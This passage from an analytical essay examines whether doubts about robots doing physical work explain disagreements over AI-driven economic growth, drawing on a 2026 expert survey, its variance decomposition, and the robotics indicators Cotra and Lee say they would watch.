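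In Cotra and Lee, Lee estimates that robots will take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to mass use, which is not far from Alexander's median for office work. Lee expects it to take 50 years before AI can do without people, so most of that time must come from other delays, such as the wait for a durable prototype and the last few tasks that robots can't do.

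## Is non-computer work really the central disagreement?

If people forecast slow growth mainly because they doubt that robots will take over physical work, they should forecast much faster growth once they assume that capable robots exist. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this with a survey that asked economists and others to forecast American growth if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. The median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s under that assumption, and 2.5% without it.

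An economy growing by 3.5% a year takes about 20 years to double, while Binder's robot economy doubles about once a year. The economists had agreed to assume the robots, so doubts about robots can't explain most of that gap unless the economists didn't really accept the assumption.

### Growth forecasts that assume capable robots

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public.

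Karger and colleagues gave them three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, robots do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid one, robots can help in any home or factory in the world, and AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

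That last condition rules out Lee's worn-out elbow motor but not slow adoption, because the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many robots anyone has built or bought.

| Group | Average chance given to the rapid scenario | Median growth forecast for 2045–49 | The same, assuming the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
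| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast is close to 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, although a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in the rapid scenario.

The survey also asked about growth up to 2030, but those answers are weak evidence about robots. They cover the five years to the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe the end of that year, so the robots could arrive after the forecast period. The forecasts for 2045–49 are a better test because they allow about 15 years to build and install the machines.

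### Why the robots made so little difference

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues published a few dozen of these explanations, which an AI tool had picked out as well argued, so they show how some respondents reasoned but not how common each argument was.

Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the scenarios as written most often assumed faster progress in cognitive AI and slower progress in robotics. The researchers find this reassuring because it suggests that respondents read the scenarios in similar ways. But it also makes it harder to tell from the forecasts how much robots matter. A respondent who imagined brilliant AI and mediocre robots may have forecast low growth because of doubts about robotics, which the rapid scenario was supposed to remove.

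One economist accepted the premise about robots and still forecast 3.5% growth. This respondent expected robots to bring manufacturing back to the United States and make personal care much cheaper, but thought growth would peak while firms were adopting the technology and then fall. If the boom came in 2040–45, a forecast for 2045–49 would miss it, even if it were very large. For example, an economy that grew by 20% a year from 2032 to 2042 would end up about six times as big, and could then grow by an ordinary 3% a year in the period the survey asked about.

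Some economists also cited physical delays. One who expected little change by 2030 wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first," and others mentioned energy, chips and the construction of data centres. These are good reasons to expect slow growth in the first few years, but weaker ones to expect it two decades later. Economists most often attributed modest growth to slow adoption, which they compared to the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers.

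A few respondents described limits that would remain even if machines did all the work. One economist thought growth couldn't stay above about 20% a year, because of natural resources, politics and how much people can consume. Another, who forecast only 1.5% growth up to 2030, argued that if the gains from AI go to a few people, there will be too little demand for what it produces.

Reliance on past growth rates may also have lowered the forecasts. One superforecaster expected machines to do practically any task cheaply by 2050, with growth limited only by the laws of physics. The respondent arrived at a growth figure by roughly doubling America's 5.3% average from 1949 to 1969. That method gives a figure close to past growth rates, however good the robots are. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past, because the survey displayed historical data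 prominently beside each question.

The forecasts for employment suggest another explanation. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of the labour force in skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13% in 2025 to 8% in 2050, while the share in care and service jobs rises from 46% to 57%. AI experts expect a smaller rise in care and service jobs, to about 50%. If most people work in these jobs, cost disease could keep GDP growth low even if the output of goods grew rapidly. But in this scenario robots can do most physical tasks as cheaply as people, so the economists must either expect customers to insist on human carers or doubt that the robots will be good enough.

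Economists may not have based these job forecasts on what AI can do. They were more pessimistic about the growth of blue-collar jobs between 2025 and 2030 than of white-collar ones, although AI had so far made much more progress at office work. Their forecasts were also unrelated to a standard measure of how exposed each occupation is to language models. The forecasts look more like an extension of existing trends, in which factory jobs shrink and care jobs grow.

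### Do experts disagree about AI or about its effects?

Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and reached a different conclusion. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote. He thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and less about how quickly people will adopt it or how well its services can replace human ones.

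Cunningham's table partly supports him. The lowest forecast in it, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, adds 0.07 percentage points a year to growth and assumes that AI will affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Another, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, has growth of 18% a year and assumes that machines can do every task within 20 years. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's growth model GATE, says he doesn't expect growth to average 30% over the next ten years, partly because he thinks fast growth will come later than the model implies.

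But "how fast AI will improve" covers robots as well as software. Goldman Sachs, for example, forecast the effects of AI without robotics and left physical and outdoor jobs out of its estimate. Its economists weren't arguing that robots would come late. A disagreement about AI's progress, in Cunningham's sense, can therefore be a disagreement about non-computer work.

Some of the published models also disagree about the economics. Cunningham quotes a statement that in GATE, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti put computer work at a third of GDP and calculated that making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% in total. AI takes over roughly a third of the economy in both calculations, but the gain of about a fifth is annual in GATE and happens only once in Jones and Tonetti's. Part of the difference comes from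 how much investment each allows for, which is an assumption about the economy rather than about AI.

Karger and colleagues measured the two kinds of disagreement using variance decomposition. Each person gave a middle estimate of growth, a low estimate that they thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high estimate it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers fitted one bell curve to each person's answers for the rapid scenario and another to their answers with no scenario assumed. From these two curves, they worked out what the person must expect if AI progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled everyone's curves and divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, among four sources.

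| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2045–49 | Share |
|---|---|
| A forecaster is unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario | 75.3% |
| Forecasters disagree about growth in a given scenario | 19.4% |
| A forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Forecasters disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

By this measure, disagreement about AI's effects is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about its progress. Both are much smaller than individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

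A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario less than about a 7% chance, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But the typical economist thinks rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so raising its probability from 7% to 20% adds only about 0.13 points to the overall forecast. That is much smaller than the disagreement among economists who all assume the rapid scenario. The middle half of their growth forecasts run from 3.0% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.5 points.

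The result would be different for people who expect rapid AI progress to raise growth much more. In a made-up example in the paper's appendix, two forecasters think rapid progress would raise growth from around 2% to 6% or 8%, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. The same method then attributes about three and a half times as much of the spread in their forecasts to disagreement about AI's progress as to disagreement about its effects. So both views could be right, Cunningham's about the people who build AI and write growth models of it, and Karger and colleagues' about economists in general.

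The survey is also poorly suited to comparing fast and slow forecasts. Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% a year so that extreme answers wouldn't dominate the pooled variance. Someone who expects 100% growth therefore counts the same as someone who expects 10%, which removes most of the gap between Binder and the median economist. They also say that their sample may not include the people who expect the fastest progress.

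Some further evidence suggests that economists' growth forecasts don't depend much on how fast they expect AI to improve. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts on AI, asked its members a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. Yet the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys, and for the late 2040s it was 3.0% in the panel and 2.5% in the main survey. The two groups were different people, so this doesn't prove that anybody changed their mind about AI while keeping the same view of growth, but it fits the finding that economists expect rapid progress to have only a modest effect.

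These are also the panel's most recent published odds for a scenario that includes robots able to work in any home or factory. The median was 23% among its AI industry and policy experts and 15% among its superforecasters. Everyone answered before METR's November findings about how much faster AI research had become, so they might give higher odds today. But those findings were about computer work and wouldn't by themselves be a reason to expect better robots by 2030.

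### Which disputes are about robots?

Two people could forecast different growth because they disagree about when AI will master computer work, whether AI will then speed up its own development, whether robots will follow, or how much output will rise as a result. The table groups some of the main disputes under these four questions.

| Who disagrees | What they roughly agree on, or assume | What most of the gap comes from |
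|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, and Erdil and Besiroglu | After automation, the economy doubles every year or two | When AI masters computer work |
| Kokotajlo, and Narayanan and Kapoor | AI at its present level will spread like other technologies | Whether AI research leads to something far more capable, and how fast institutions let it act |
| Cotra and Lee | AI could have the necessary mental abilities within ten years | Whether robots follow soon |
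| Jones and McCluskey | Tasks that are hard to automate hold growth back | When robots can do them |
| Barnett, and Kording and Marinescu | AI does computer work while physical work stays human | How much output rises |
| Binder and the median economist in the survey | Robots can do most physical tasks | How much output rises |

Non-computer work is the main issue for Cotra and Lee, and for Jones and McCluskey. It also matters in the dispute between Barnett and the two researchers at Penn, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between computer work and physical work.

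Non-computer work explains little of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and the two Epoch AI contributors. Even if they agreed about robots, their forecasts would still differ by about two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend much on robots either.

The speed of AI research is a dispute in its own right, but it also affects when robots arrive. In *AI 2027*, for example, a superintelligence designs them. Similarly, Cotra and Lee disagree partly over how quickly AI much smarter than the best humans could invent a replacement for ordinary robots. Cotra says it is hard to put the chance of this happening quickly very low.

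The survey is most useful for judging Binder's remark that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen. That is nearly true for economists like Jones and Tonetti, because growth explodes in their model if machines eventually do every task. But many of the economists in the survey forecast slow growth even after assuming that machines could do most physical work. Either they think that limits on adoption, limits on demand or a preference for human service would still hold the economy back, or they didn't believe the assumption.

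The published growth forecasts can't separate these explanations, because each scenario changes both AI's mental abilities and its robots. An economist who forecasts 3.5% might think that robots add almost nothing once AI can do all computer work, or that they account for the whole extra percentage point. Finding out would require two forecasts from the same economist, one for the rapid scenario's AI with today's robots and one for the same AI with the rapid scenario's robots. If the better robots raised the growth forecast from 3% to 3.5%, the economist would disagree with Binder about the economy. If they raised it from 3% to 15%, the two would mainly disagree about whether and when the robots will exist.

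AI's effect on non-computer work is a central disagreement among people who already agree that AI will soon do most computer work and that the economy would respond quickly to capable robots. Many people who argue about AI timelines hold both views, but most economists don't. Economists seem to expect capable robots, like earlier technologies, to take decades to raise measured growth, so better evidence about robots might change their forecasts less than people in the AI industry expect.

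### Signs that Cotra and Lee would watch

Cotra and Lee both said they would watch the number and capability of humanoid robots over the next two to three years to judge whether AI could do without people within ten years. Lee said he would look particularly at what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. He said a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

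By late 2026 robot numbers were rising fast, though few of the robots worked in factories, and robot makers had published little about repairs. Lee's first sign therefore increasingly supports Cotra's view, but there is hardly any evidence yet on the sign he cares about most.

Cotra would like to see one graph of how quickly robot hands are improving and another of how many humanoid robots are being made. She would also like to know why today's hands are poor. If a company could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls with experience. If nobody could build one at any price, engineers would still need an invention. She also said she would forecast later dates if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. It hasn't so far, judging by the progress between Physical Intelligence's 2025 and 2026 models.

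Lee and Cotra disagree about what would count as evidence if humanoid robots stay rare. Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine". He expects specialised machines to leave part of most jobs to people, so rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people were still essential. If humanoids were filling a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. Cotra would count any machine that took over work, whatever its shape.

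She would most like somebody to trace the whole process of making and powering AI chips, from the mines to TSMC's plants, and record what people and machines do at each step. This would give an estimate of how many people AI depends on, which researchers could update each year. If her forecast is right, the number should fall noticeably within a few years.
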